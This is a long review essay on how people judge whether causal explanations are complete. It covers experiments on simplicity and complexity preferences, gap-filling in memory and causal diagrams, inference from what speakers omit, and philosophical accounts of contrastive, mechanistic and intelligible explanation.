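People's preference for simple explanations is well established in experiments on diagnosis. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo asked whether people judge an explanation's simplicity by counting every cause it mentions or only its root causes.

In the first of four experiments, participants played doctors on a planet called Zorg and had to explain an alien's purple spots and itchy flippets. Some learned that Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease together always produce these symptoms. An alien can catch the two diseases separately or get both from Hummel's disease. One explanation was that the alien had Tritchet's and Morad's independently, which involves two causes, both root causes. Another was that Hummel's had caused both diseases, which involves three causes but only one root cause. Across the four experiments, participants'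 preferences followed the number of root causes, not the total number of causes. The first experiment was small because only 36 of its 68 participants passed the reading checks.

People seem to want fewer root causes for the Zorg diseases and more in Reddit explanations. The inevitability view can explain this difference well. Tritchet's and Morad's together always cause the symptoms, so the symptoms had to appear on either explanation. Since neither explanation makes the outcome more inevitable, participants can choose on other grounds, such as how much of a coincidence it would be to catch two diseases separately. Zemla and colleagues had made the same point about an earlier experiment by Lombrozo in which causes always produced their effects. Pacer and Lombrozo also found a stronger preference for a single root cause when that cause was strongly linked to its effects, as one would expect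 if people accept one cause more readily when it seems sufficient.

Experiments that varied how reliably causes produce their effects also support this view. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* proposes that people use two rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable beforehand and complexity as a sign that it fits what happened. Two of its studies found a stronger preference for simplicity when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes. If one cause always produces the outcome, adding a second can't make the outcome more likely. Two further studies found a stronger preference for simplicity in explanations of physical systems than of social ones. The Reddit questions were about history, public health, law and social policy, where readers have less reason to expect one cause to be enough.

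People sometimes prefer simple explanations even when these aren't more probable, though. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults. Alternatively, worn gears would make it run slow and a winding malfunction would make it skip. If each of the three problems is present in 80% of such clocks, the probability that a clock has only the misplaced plugs is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The probability that it has only the other two problems is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, so the more complex explanation is four times as likely.

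In three studies with 982 participants, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tended to ignore the causes an explanation ruled out. Someone who does this compares 80% for the plugs with 64% for the other two problems, and wrongly favours the plugs. Likewise, readers in the experiment on China's population who learned only about exemptions from the policy probably didn't think the explanation ruled out people living longer. The single explanations would then have scored lower because they omitted causes, not because they seemed to rule any out.

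People may like simplicity for an even more general reason, which is that they like efficiency. In *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, Jones describes seven preregistered experiments in which Friedman and colleagues linked the liking for simplicity to a liking for seeing goals achieved without wasted means, whether or not the goal is to explain something. If that is right, people should dislike a second cause when the first would have been enough alone, but mind it much less when the outcome needed both.

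### Matching the event, and the right kind of detail

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, tried to reconcile the two bodies of work by proposing that people want explanations to be as complex as the events they explain. They wrote simple and complex versions of scenarios such as a university having a great year. In the simple version, the university had entered a national top twenty. The complex version added that nearly all its graduates had found jobs or further study and that the new students had excellent grades. In the first of four studies, people expected a satisfying explanation of the complex versions to be somewhat more complex than one of the simple versions (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale).

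The third study, in which 523 people judged actual explanations, is the most informative. For each extra point of complexity in the explanation, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple. The difference only partly supports the idea that people prefer explanations whose complexity matches the event's, because they still preferred more complex explanations of simple events. Lim and Oppenheimer acknowledge that people also seem to like complexity in general.

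The number of causes contributed little to the complexity of those explanations. Other participants had written them, giving an average of 1.29 causes for complex events and 1.26 for simple ones. They used more words for the complex events and said more about the causes they had chosen. If people want enough causes to make an outcome inevitable, it is odd that they give so few in their own explanations. Perhaps they think one well-described cause is enough, or they can't think of another.

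But extra words don't always help. In *Which Parts of Scientific Explanations are Most Important?*, Rottman and Keil (2011) split explanations of topics such as fibre optics and the body clock into statements on separate cards and shuffled them. Sixteen students rated how important each card was for understanding the topic, then drew diagrams showing which cards elaborated on which. On average, they rated a card 0.88 points higher on a nine-point scale than the cards that elaborated on it.

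A second experiment varied the kind of elaboration. Participants read a card stating that the body clock of mammals is in a small region of the brain. Some also read cards explaining how this region receives information about light and so keeps the body in step with day and night. Others read cards with anatomical detail too technical for a non-specialist to follow. The technical detail did not make the original card seem more important, and Rottman and Keil concluded that elaboration matters when it gives the reader some insight. They measured how important the parts of an explanation seemed, not how complete the whole seemed, but their result still suggests that the longer Reddit answers did well because of what the extra words explained.

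### How jurors judge a story

Jurors hear a great deal of evidence, often out of order. Hastie and Pennington argue that jurors first turn this evidence into a story that explains it, then decide from that story instead of from the raw evidence. *Jury decision making*, from the Open University, gives the example that X murdered Y because X was in financial difficulties and stood to inherit. A rival story is that Z killed Y and framed X, since Z would inherit if X were convicted.

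In this theory, known as the story model, jurors judge a story partly by its coverage (how much of the evidence it accounts for) and partly by its coherence, which combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A story is complete when it has all the parts people expect in a story of its type, so a murder story with no motive would seem incomplete. In one experiment, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy it was to construct a story from the evidence. This affected verdicts even though participants remembered the evidence equally well, which suggests that they were responding to the story itself.

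An explanation can seem complete without making the outcome seem inevitable. Most people who are short of money and expect an inheritance don't murder anyone, yet jurors could find the story about X complete. They may want enough causes to make sense of the murder, which is a lower standard than making it certain. The two causes in the story also form a stronger motive together, because debt without an inheritance gives X little reason to kill Y, and an inheritance without debt gives less reason than the two combined.

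### Why a second cause helps in one study and hurts in another

Korman and Khemlani's ratings appear to conflict with those of Zemla and colleagues, partly because they made different comparisons. Zemla and colleagues found that an explanation of China's population was better with two separate causes than with one. Korman and Khemlani found that an explanation of the Zindo seemed less complete with two separate causes than with a chain. In the Zindo data, the closest match to Zemla and colleagues' comparison is between a common effect, which has two causes, and a single link. The common effect was rated 0.31 points higher, although Korman and Khemlani did not report a separate test of that difference.

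The findings still conflict on what is worth adding to an explanation. Participants who read about the Zindo gave more credit for going one step further back in the causal chain than for adding a second cause. On Reddit, the number of root causes was correlated with an explanation's quality, but the number of steps was not.

One possible reason is that Korman and Khemlani asked how complete an explanation was, while Zemla and colleagues asked how good it was. A second cause might make an answer more useful without making it seem more complete. The Reddit study did ask about gaps, but the correlations of gaps and root causes with quality don't show how gaps and root causes relate to each other. If −0.65 for gaps and 0.64 for root causes are treated as ordinary correlations, the correlation between gaps and root causes could be anywhere from nearly −1 to about 0.17. Zemla and colleagues made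 their raw data public, so anyone could check whether readers saw fewer gaps in explanations with more root causes.

The materials differed as well. Readers know that populations grow for many reasons, but they know nothing about Zindos and so have no reason to expect a second cause. This difference probably contributed, but it can't explain why participants rated the chain so much higher than the common effect, since they knew equally little about both.

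A third possibility is that readers understood the causes differently. "A causes C and B causes C" sounds like two ways of getting C, each enough alone. When people treat causes this way, finding one gives them less reason to believe in the other. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) call this inference explaining away in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. A student who offers two such causes for one event may seem to be guessing. Longer lives and payable fines, by contrast, both add people to the same population, so readers can accept both.

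This third account is the most plausible, because Korman and Khemlani's own reasoning allows for it. They assign two models to a common effect because they take its causes to be separate, so their theory should count an explanation with two cooperating causes as complete. If so, the two views agree about China's population and disagree about less than they first seem to.

An experiment could test all three possibilities at once. Participants would read about either a Zindo or a wilting houseplant. Some would learn that either of two causes is enough to produce the outcome, and others that both are needed. They would then read an explanation that gives one cause or both, with the shorter version padded to the same length, and rate either its completeness or its quality. If the wording of the question is responsible, the second cause should raise ratings of quality but not of completeness.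 If familiarity is responsible, the second cause should raise ratings for the houseplant but not for the Zindo. If the way the causes combine is responsible, the second cause should raise both kinds of rating for both topics, but only when both causes are needed.

The same experiment could test the two theories against each other by adding a chain with unreliable links. Suppose releasing the valve engages the pump half the time, and engaging the pump narrows the aperture half the time. Releasing the valve then narrows the aperture only a quarter of the time. The chain still fits into one mental model if readers picture only the case in which each step works, so on Korman and Khemlani's theory it should seem about as complete as a reliable chain. If people want the outcome to seem inevitable, they should rate the unreliable chain as much less complete.

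## The view that people fill in most gaps without noticing them

Someone who reads that breathing in pollen caused the hiker's sneezing probably already knows that pollen irritates the nose. On this view, the reader fills in that step without noticing that the explanation left it out. An explanation should therefore seem incomplete only when readers can't fill a gap themselves, or when it omits something they expected to see.

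One might infer this view from several lines of research, mostly on memory, conversation or probability, but it is not a fully developed theory. The diagram experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues come closest to testing it.

### Removing causes from familiar diagrams

Kleinberg and Marsh had found that people given complex causal diagrams made the same everyday choices as people given no information, while diagrams showing only the relevant paths led to better choices. That raised the question of whether people would trust a diagram with parts removed.

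To find out which causes people expect to see, Kleinberg and colleagues asked 72 people open questions on 22 topics, such as why volcanoes erupt, and counted the causes they named. They chose eight of the topics and drew a diagram of each from the scientific literature. They then made two shorter versions of each diagram, one without the cause people had named most often and one without the cause named least often. For grey hair, these causes were ageing and illness. In the first experiment, 150 people rated a diagram on each topic, some complete and some with a cause missing.

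The second experiment, which 149 people completed, used new diagrams of the same topics with longer causal chains. This time the shorter versions lacked either a root cause or a direct cause, meaning the last cause before the outcome. In both experiments participants answered five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 6, and none was about how complete the diagram was. The mean ratings were as follows.

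| Question | Exp. 1: complete | Exp. 1: most-named cause missing | Exp. 1: least-named cause missing | Exp. 2: complete | Exp. 2: direct cause missing | Exp. 2: root cause missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you believe it? | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.72 | 4.25 | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Does it fit what you know? | 4.29 | 4.01 | 4.62 | 4.01 | 4.11 | 4.02 |
| Could you explain it to a friend? | 4.30 | 4.03 | 4.53 | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.23 |
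| Would it help you decide? | 3.90 | 3.63 | 4.01 | 3.57 | 3.74 | 3.59 |
| Do you trust it? | 4.27 | 3.95 | 4.50 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 3.90 |

In the first experiment, removing the expected cause reliably lowered all five ratings, while removing the unexpected one reliably raised three of them, including trust. People therefore trusted a diagram of grey hair more when it left out illness, which is a cause according to the scientific literature. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the many people who believe cold air causes colds may distrust public health guidance that doesn't mention it. They suggest including cold air in the diagram and showing that it has no causal link to the illness.

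In the second experiment, no rating changed reliably. The experiment would probably have detected a fall in trust of 0.32 points, the size found in the first, because it had the same design and almost as many participants.

In the second experiment, though, only removing the direct cause can produce a skipped step, and only if an arrow then joins the cause before it to the outcome. Removing a root cause makes the chain start later, like leaving out the free afternoon that sent the hiker into the woods. Trust hardly changed when the direct cause was removed, going from 3.95 to 3.94.

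The two experiments are also hard to compare. In the first, Kleinberg and colleagues knew which causes people expected to see, but in the second, they chose which steps to remove by their position in the chain. Few people may have expected to see the missing steps in the formation of an earthquake. If so, removing them did no harm because they were unexpected, regardless of their position. An experiment that removed both expected and unexpected steps from the same chain could settle this.

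After the ratings, participants saw their incomplete diagrams again with the missing cause restored in orange, and chose the main reason for its absence. Some participants in the first experiment had written that the rest of the diagram implied the missing cause, so the second experiment offered this as an option. It was the most common choice, at 45.5% for direct causes and 42.6% for root causes. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the missing causes were there all along. But participants chose this reason only after seeing the missing cause, when people can easily feel they already knew it, so even someone who had never thought of it could honestly call it implied.

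### Remembering a moment that nobody showed

Memory for short videos provides better evidence that people can fill a gap without knowing it. In *Event Completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed adults videos of someone launching an object, such as a basketball, with the moment of release or contact cut out. When the next shot showed the ball flying towards the hoop, many viewers said seconds later that they had seen the release. They made this mistake less often when the next shot did not imply a throw.

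Viewers might have done this only because they had seen so many basketball shots. Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, tested this on 206 people with animations of unfamiliar machinery. In one, a bar seemed about to hit a ball, and the video cut to the ball knocking over a cylinder. When shown a picture of the missing moment, people who watched videos like this said they had seen it 71% of the time. When the video cut instead to cylinders pumping up and down, with no ball in sight, the figure was 38%, not far above the 31% for altered pictures that had never appeared. A third group, who had seen the moment of contact or release, recognised it 82% of the time.

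This finding seems to strongly support the view, because viewers closed the gap so quickly that they mistook the missing part for something they had seen. A second experiment, with 272 people, makes it harder to apply the finding to written explanations. In it, Kominsky and colleagues separated the ball's flight from its effects. When the ball remained visible after the cut, people falsely remembered the launch 65% of the time, and whether the ball went on to hit anything made no reliable difference. When a cylinder fell over but the ball was not shown, people falsely remembered the launch only 36% of the time. So viewers had to be able to follow the object across the cut, and seeing an effect that needed a cause was not enough to make them fill one in.

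In the third experiment, turning a dart into a ball of paper between shots did not detectably reduce the false memories, although people generally noticed the change. Skipping about a second of the flight reduced the false memories from 78% to 67.5%.

A written explanation has no flight path to follow. The nearest equivalent may be an event that two sentences share, such as breathing in pollen, but this is a guess. Kominsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither knowing a lot about the kind of event in the video nor being warned that the test was about false memory changed the effect. If readers filled in missing steps by the same process, it shouldn't matter how well they knew the subject, but the best explanation of the diagram results is that it does.

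The effect seems secure. Boger and Strickland (2025) include it among well-characterised distortions of memory, though Strickland helped to discover it and so is not a neutral judge.

### Working out what a speaker left unsaid

People who hear an explanation know that someone chose what to put in it. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who must pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, it is natural to guess that anatomy was her weak subject. Nobody concludes that physiology played no part, even though she doesn't mention it.

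Listeners can make this guess because people are fairly consistent in which causes they cite. They tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs two causes, but more often cite the usual one when either would be enough. In the first experiment, 154 participants watched animations in which two balls, or two office workers, produced an outcome. One cause was unusual, either a ball that was unlikely to get past a barrier or a worker who had come in against instructions. Participants cited it 89% of the time when the outcome needed both causes and 32% when either was enough.

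Participants then saw which explanation a fictional participant had chosen, without learning which cause was the unusual one. When the outcome needed both causes, they inferred quite confidently that the cited cause was unusual (85 on a scale where 100 meant certain). When either cause was enough, they leaned slightly towards thinking the cited cause was not the unusual one (41).

In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which of two causes was unusual but not whether the outcome had needed both. They leaned towards thinking that both were needed when the explanation cited the unusual cause (74 out of 100), and that one would have been enough when it cited the usual cause (27). So even when an explanation cites only one cause, a listener can infer that a second was also necessary.

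Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possibility after someone hears the explanation. In this experiment, people chose the unusual cause 87% of the time when both causes were needed and 33% of the time when one was enough. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, then on hearing the unusual cause a listener should believe that both were needed with probability

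0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is close to the participants' 74. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 as the matching figure for an explanation that cites the usual cause, and this too is close to what participants said. But that figure appears to be a slip. People chose the usual cause 13% of the time when both were needed and 67% of the time when one was enough, so the rule gives 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants made the inference in the right direction but more cautiously than the rule recommends.

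Suppose someone says of the hiker in pollen season, "It was the cold that did it." Because pollen is everywhere and colds are less common, a listener might infer that the pollen also mattered but the speaker thought it too obvious to mention, and therefore see no gap in the explanation.

However, the experiments made such inferences easy. Participants saw both causes and chose between two possibilities on a slider, whereas a reader who meets a skipped step isn't given a list of what it might be. People can also take an omission as a sign of ignorance. In the first diagram experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, participants attributed the absence of an expected cause to the designer's ignorance 28.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for an unexpected cause.

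### Ignoring causes that are absent

Readers may also miss an omission because they never think of the missing cause. The explanation then seems as complete to them as if they had filled the gap, even though they have added nothing.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo illustrate the tendency with Alice, who gets a glass of water because she is thirsty. Someone could accept this explanation without considering whether Alice also wanted to water her plants or put out a fire. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call an explanation "agnostic" if it leaves such possibilities open and "atheist" if it rules them out. An atheist explanation that listed every other reason for fetching water would never end, so ignoring absent causes is usually sensible.

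But as with the museum clock, people ignore absent causes even when an explanation explicitly rules them out. In the first study, of 291 people, participants wrongly judged one common fault more likely than a pair of faults, by 1.13 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Among participants who judged the cause of the observed problems and showed a clear pattern in their answers, about three times as many ignored the absent causes as took them into account.

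In a second study, with 389 people, some of the problems made the absences matter. For example, a factory had used exactly four ounces of oil, and workers could have refilled machine A, which takes four ounces, or machines B and C, which take two each. If they had refilled B as well as A, they would have used more than four ounces. In problems like this, 52% of participants ignored the absent causes and 34% took them into account. In problems where the absences made no difference, 63% ignored them and 16% took them into account.

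The third study, with 302 people, went further by giving the absences names and effects. In one version a machine was either on or not, while in the other it was in high-power or low-power mode, and even low-power mode used a little electricity. The average bias towards the simpler explanation disappeared in the second version. When participants wrote their own explanations, 24% of those in the first version mentioned the machines that were not on, while nearly all of those in the second mentioned the machines in low-power mode.

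This may be why people didn't mind that the diagram of grey hair left out illness. Most people would think of ageing unprompted, but few would think of illness, and people don't notice the absence of a cause they haven't thought of. The studies don't quite establish this, because Vrantsidis and Lombrozo told participants which causes were absent. Participants gave those absences too little weight, which is a different mistake from failing to notice that an explanation never mentioned a cause.

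### Where filling in fails

*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* found that people rated explanations higher when the missing steps were spelled out, which suggests that readers don't supply every step themselves. In its example about twins and tsunamis, the supposed mechanism was that parents of twins become good at spotting fine differences, which helps them notice subtle signs of an approaching wave. In the first experiment, mechanisms like this one raised the average rating of the explanations from 4.61 to 5.29 on a nine-point scale. When a later experiment put the mechanism into the explanation itself, ratings rose by about two points.

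But readers knew little that could fill these gaps, so we should expect these results if people fill in gaps using what they know. The results are evidence only against the stronger claim that people fill in every kind of gap.

A further experiment, with 405 people, suggests that readers who don't notice a missing step in an explanation may still be unable to apply it to a new case. Participants judged whether an expert on art forgery or a motivational speaker was more likely to detect a tsunami early. Reading the mechanism that linked raising twins to early detection made people more inclined to choose the person whose skill fitted it, in this case the forgery expert. Seeing strong statistical evidence for the link made no detectable difference to such judgments.

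People may not fill in a missing step even when they know it. Exercise makes people thirsty, thirst makes them drink, and people readily agree that exercise causes drinking. But they are reluctant to say that sex causes nausea, even though sex can cause pregnancy and pregnancy can cause nausea. Johnson and Ahn place the first chain within one island of knowledge and the second across two. An explanation that skips a step within an island should seem natural, while one that skips a step between islands may seem odd even to a reader who knows every link.

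The third difficulty comes from work by Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), which Kleinberg and colleagues summarise. People who learned about the intermediate links in a causal chain came to think that the overall relationship was weaker. Suppose a reader believes that pollen makes a hiker sneeze 90% of the time, then learns that pollen first irritates the nose and that the irritation leads to sneezing. If the reader gives each link a probability of 90%, the probability for the whole chain falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But the irritation was always part of the process, so learning about it doesn't make pollen any less likely to cause sneezing.

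If people had already filled in the intermediate link, hearing about it should have changed nothing. The weakening therefore suggests that they had treated the cause and effect as directly connected. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this work used fictitious diseases and genes, which nobody has background knowledge about, and that familiar topics might give a different result.

### One mental model or a filled gap

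Korman and Khemlani's theory can account for the second diagram experiment without assuming that people fill in the gap, because a path with a skipped step still fits in one mental model. On this theory, a reader can find the hiker's explanation complete without knowing anything about irritated noses. Both views therefore predict that skipping a step in a familiar path won't change the ratings, so the diagram result doesn't favor either one.

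The views differ on unfamiliar subjects. People gave the single link about the Zindo a low rating, which favours the view that they fill in gaps from what they know.

The first diagram experiment also fits poorly with the single-model theory. Ageing and illness are separate causes of grey hair, so removing ageing should leave fewer models and make the diagram seem more complete, but people trusted it less without ageing. This doesn't refute the theory, because trust is not the same as completeness, but it suggests that people compare an explanation with what they expected it to include, which the theory doesn't cover.

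### Marked gaps and skipped steps

People seem most likely to notice when an explanation leaves out a separate cause they expected. They also seem to notice when it leaves two statements unconnected, at least if they cannot connect them from their own knowledge, and when it gives no mechanism between things with no obvious link. They seem to overlook missing steps in a familiar sequence and missing causes they would not have thought of anyway.

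How readily readers notice a marked gap probably also depends on what they already know. Readers supplied the unstated links between David's book and the broken vase. Likewise, someone who knows that pollen irritates the nose may hardly notice when an explanation of the sneezing doesn't connect the pollen to the irritation. The broken chains that people rated as less complete took the form "A causes X and B causes C", and readers can't connect those two claims unless they know how X leads to B.

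An explainer can also admit a gap, and this may not do much harm. The twins experiments included a "mechanism pointer", a statement that some path connected the cause to the effect, without the details. One pointer was that raising twins might affect how people process patterns and eventually help them detect a tsunami. In one experiment, a pointer did not reliably improve ratings compared with no mechanism (4.73 against 4.32). In another, it did reliably improve them, and the full mechanism was not reliably better than the pointer (4.72 against 4.34). When the information was part of the explanation itself, the pointer added half a point and the full mechanism added about two.

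People never rated explanations with an admitted gap reliably lower than explanations that silently skipped the mechanism. But the pointers hinted at the mechanism and presented the connection as something researchers expected, so they were not pure gaps. Participants also rated how good the explanations were, and admitting that something is missing could make an explanation seem both better and less complete.

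Nobody appears to have compared marked gaps with skipped steps while measuring both how complete readers judge an explanation to be and what they notice. An experimenter could start with two causal chains, one about hay fever and one about a Zindo. Some participants would read the whole chain, others a version that skips a step, and others a version that removes the same step and leaves the two ends unconnected. They would then rate how complete the explanation was and identify which statements they had read from a list that included the missing step.

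If people fill in steps from what they know, readers of the skipped-step version should rate the hay fever chain as complete and often claim to have read about the irritation, but they should rate the Zindo chain as incomplete. If a chain only has to fit into one mental model to seem complete, they should rate both chains as complete, and they could still correctly remember that the text left out the step.

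## The view that completeness depends on the question asked

An explanation of hay fever that leaves out the irritation is enough for someone deciding whether to go for a walk, but not for someone developing a nasal spray. Several philosophers conclude that an explanation is complete or incomplete only as an answer to a particular question.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel held that every "why" question implies a contrast. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues, in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a reporter asks why he robbed banks, Sutton replies in one version that banks are where the money is, and in another that he loved doing it. The first answer explains why he robbed banks rather than bakeries, and the second explains why he kept robbing instead of finding a job. Likewise, a driver's drunkenness may explain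 why there was an accident at all, but not why it happened at 16:02:34.726 rather than four-tenths of a second later.

### Which details count

Craver and Kaplan worked out this view for science in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argued that only relevant detail improves an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on a contrast. They were defending mechanistic explanation, which explains something by describing the parts that produce it, what those parts do and how they are organised. Critics had objected that this approach implies that adding accurate detail always improves an explanation, although scientists often leave detail out on purpose.

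An explanation can address why an outcome P occurred rather than an alternative P'. According to Kohar's *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (2018), Craver and Kaplan define the complete mechanism for such a contrast as "all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P versus P'". A factor is constitutively relevant if it is a working part of the mechanism and changing it would turn P into P'. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors explains the contrast better, while other details add nothing to the explanation. Hempel had despaired of explaining every aspect of an event, but a contrast limits the task to explaining one difference.

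Complete explanations can still be long. The nerve signals and the chest muscles help explain why the hiker sneezed instead of not sneezing, as does almost anything else that, if different, would have stopped the sneeze. According to *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation will often be unwieldy, and that people have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out.

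Kohar suggests a more lenient rule. An answer to a "why" question should identify at least one change to the mechanism that would have produced the alternative the questioner had in mind, but it need not list every such change. He requires completeness only of descriptions of the whole mechanism, so a good answer can come from an incomplete description.

### One explanation and two questions

Suppose the hiker had a mild cold all day but spent the morning indoors without sneezing. In the afternoon the hiker went out with a companion who had no cold. Both breathed in pollen, but only the hiker sneezed. Someone explains, "Being outside caused the hiker to breathe in pollen. Breathing in pollen caused the sneezing."

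If the question is why the hiker sneezed in the afternoon and not in the morning, citing the outing and the pollen is a complete answer by Kohar's rule, because without them the hiker wouldn't have sneezed in the afternoon either. Mentioning the cold wouldn't help, because the hiker had it all day.

If the question is why the hiker sneezed and the companion didn't, the same two sentences leave a causal gap. Removing the pollen would have stopped the sneezing, but the hiker's walk would still have differed from the companion's, because the companion breathed in pollen too. Removing the cold would have made the two walks alike. The explanation therefore has to mention the cold to answer this question, though not to answer the other.

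Craver and Kaplan's definition is stricter if one extends it from the parts of a mechanism to causes like these. Even the answer about the morning would then be incomplete, because blocking the irritation would also have prevented the sneezing. The example shows that completeness can change with the question, but how much an answer must include also depends on which of the two rules one uses.

### Labels in place of mechanisms

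Suppose the explanation said that breathing in pollen set off a reaction in the nose, which caused the sneezing. The word "reaction" seems to add a step but means little more than that something happened. Philosophers call such a word a filler term. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) describes mechanism sketches as explanations that leave crucial details unspecified or hide them behind filler terms.

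Craver's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw quote his later remark that "channel" was once a filler term in the explanation of this pulse. It stood for some activity or mechanism that scientists had not yet identified.

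Participants rated two-link chains about the Zindo higher than single links. A filler term turns one link into two, so it might make an explanation seem more complete to readers who judge completeness by the number of links, while adding almost nothing to its measured completeness. The Zindo experiments didn't test this.

But not every abstract term is a filler term. Krickel and colleagues discuss a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues (2017), who treated 90 brain regions as points in a network and linked them by how closely their activity was synchronised. In patients, the regions that are normally best connected had the largest loss of centrality in the network. Patients in whom these regions were less central had worse cognitive scores.

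Krickel and colleagues argue that replacing "decrease of multilayer centrality" with a list of every patient's connections would not improve this explanation. Many patterns of connections can produce the same decrease, and the decrease is what the patients have in common. They allow that other details may matter, such as exactly how much centrality each patient has lost. They also acknowledge that the study was correlational. It didn't show that restoring centrality would improve cognition, so it can't establish that centrality passes Craver and Kaplan's test of relevance.

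### Whether somebody has to understand it

Craver and Kaplan's definition doesn't require anyone to understand an explanation, but a rival standard does. Waskan, Harmon and Horne (2014) argue in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* that lay people and scientists expect an explanation to make its subject intelligible to someone. They were challenging philosophers who treat vast computer simulations as explanations even if no human could follow them.

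In *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) had participants read about a scientist who had produced a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts in a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist came to understand the cause through the model. In another, nobody had understood it yet, but a competent scientist could. In the third, the model was too complex for anyone to understand, though it still made good predictions. Participants agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when it had produced understanding than in the other two versions. Later experiments, which measured the judgment less directly, found the same pattern among both lay people and scientists.

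*Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, an earlier study by the same group (Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues), reports the size of such differences. After the exclusion of people who had taken part before, 259 participants rated their agreement that an account was an explanation on a scale from −3 to 3.

| What participants read about the account | Fewer than five college science courses | Five or more |
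|---|---|---|
| The scientist understands how the event really happened | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| The scientist understands a possible cause, later shown to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Only beings with better memories could understand it | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| The text is too complex for anyone to understand | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| The simulation is too complex for anyone to understand | −0.61 | −0.37 |
| It refers to properties that nobody can conceive of | −0.86 | −1.10 |

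Among participants with less science training, all three kinds of unintelligible account scored reliably lower than the account that the scientist understood. Among those with more training, only the account of inconceivable properties scored reliably lower. But each average for this group is based on only about 20 to 30 responses, so the study could easily have missed real differences. The small samples also weaken the study's suggestion that people with scientific training don't require an explanation to be accurate.

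Braverman and colleagues proposed that an account only needs the capacity to make an event intelligible, but participants in the 2014 experiments gave less weight to potential understanding than to actual understanding. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo suggest caution about that result. In some of the 2014 stories, the scientist who understood the model had found high-level patterns in it, while in the others nobody had found them yet, so participants may have been responding to the patterns rather than the understanding.

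Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo avoided this problem by using simpler explanations. In their stories, a vice president tells a company chairman about a side effect of a planned programme. People were more willing to say that the chairman understood the side effect, and that the vice president had explained it, when the programme would violate a norm than when it would conform to one. Once the story stated how much each person understood, the norm no longer affected whether people said the vice president had explained the side effect. This supports the idea that people judge whether something is an explanation partly by what somebody understands.

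None of these studies examined completeness, but they suggest that an account could include every factor relevant to a contrast and most people would still not consider it an explanation.

### Whether a model has to reproduce the phenomenon

In *Productive Explanation*, van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers test a theory by turning it into a formal model, describing the phenomenon as a pattern in data, and checking whether the model can generate that pattern. On their account, the theory explains the phenomenon at least partly if the model can do this, and otherwise not at all.

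Van Dongen and colleagues apply this to the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control is like a muscle that tires with use. The theory is meant to explain why people who have just done a demanding task persevere less on the next one, but it doesn't specify how demanding the task must be or how quickly people recover. When researchers ran a large study of the effect in 2021, they had to ask the theorists what to test. Van Dongen and colleagues say that individual researchers fill in such gaps with their own unstated assumptions.

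Suppose people start with 100 units of self-control, and a hard task uses 40 while an easy one uses 10. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differ by 30 units. If people recover 5 units a minute, both groups are back to 100 after 8 minutes and the difference is gone. If they recover 1 unit a minute, some difference remains for 40 minutes. The verbal theory is compatible with both results because it leaves out the rate of recovery. A reader might never notice this gap, but anyone trying to program the model would have to choose a rate.

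But a model that reproduces a pattern may not contain the real causes. A model in which people simply get bored might produce the same drop in perseverance. Van Dongen and colleagues therefore also judge explanations by their precision, robustness and empirical relevance. The incomprehensible simulation of gamma-ray bursts might well meet their basic requirement, even though most people would hesitate to call it an explanation.

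### What readers take "why" to mean

Craver and Kaplan were recommending how to judge scientific explanations, not describing how readers judge them. Readers do at least seem to interpret a vague question as a more specific one. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, gave 100 people questions such as "Why does the mononykus have such a long tail?" and asked whether the questioner really wanted to know how the tail became long or what purpose it served. Participants chose purpose 86% of the time for animals and 95% for manufactured objects, but chose "how" 87% of the time for natural objects such as pointy rocks.

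Another 100 people saw answers and had to work out the questions. They tended to suggest purpose questions for answers that gave a purpose, and "how" questions for answers that described a process. A third group of 100 chose which question they would rather have answered. They chose the purpose question 75% of the time for animals and 92% of the time for manufactured objects, and the "how" question 80% of the time for natural objects.

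These results show that people interpret "why" as asking a particular kind of question, but they don't show that people judge completeness by a contrast. People prefer to cite pollen and a cold together even when only the cold differs between two hikers, which suggests that they don't always judge completeness that way.

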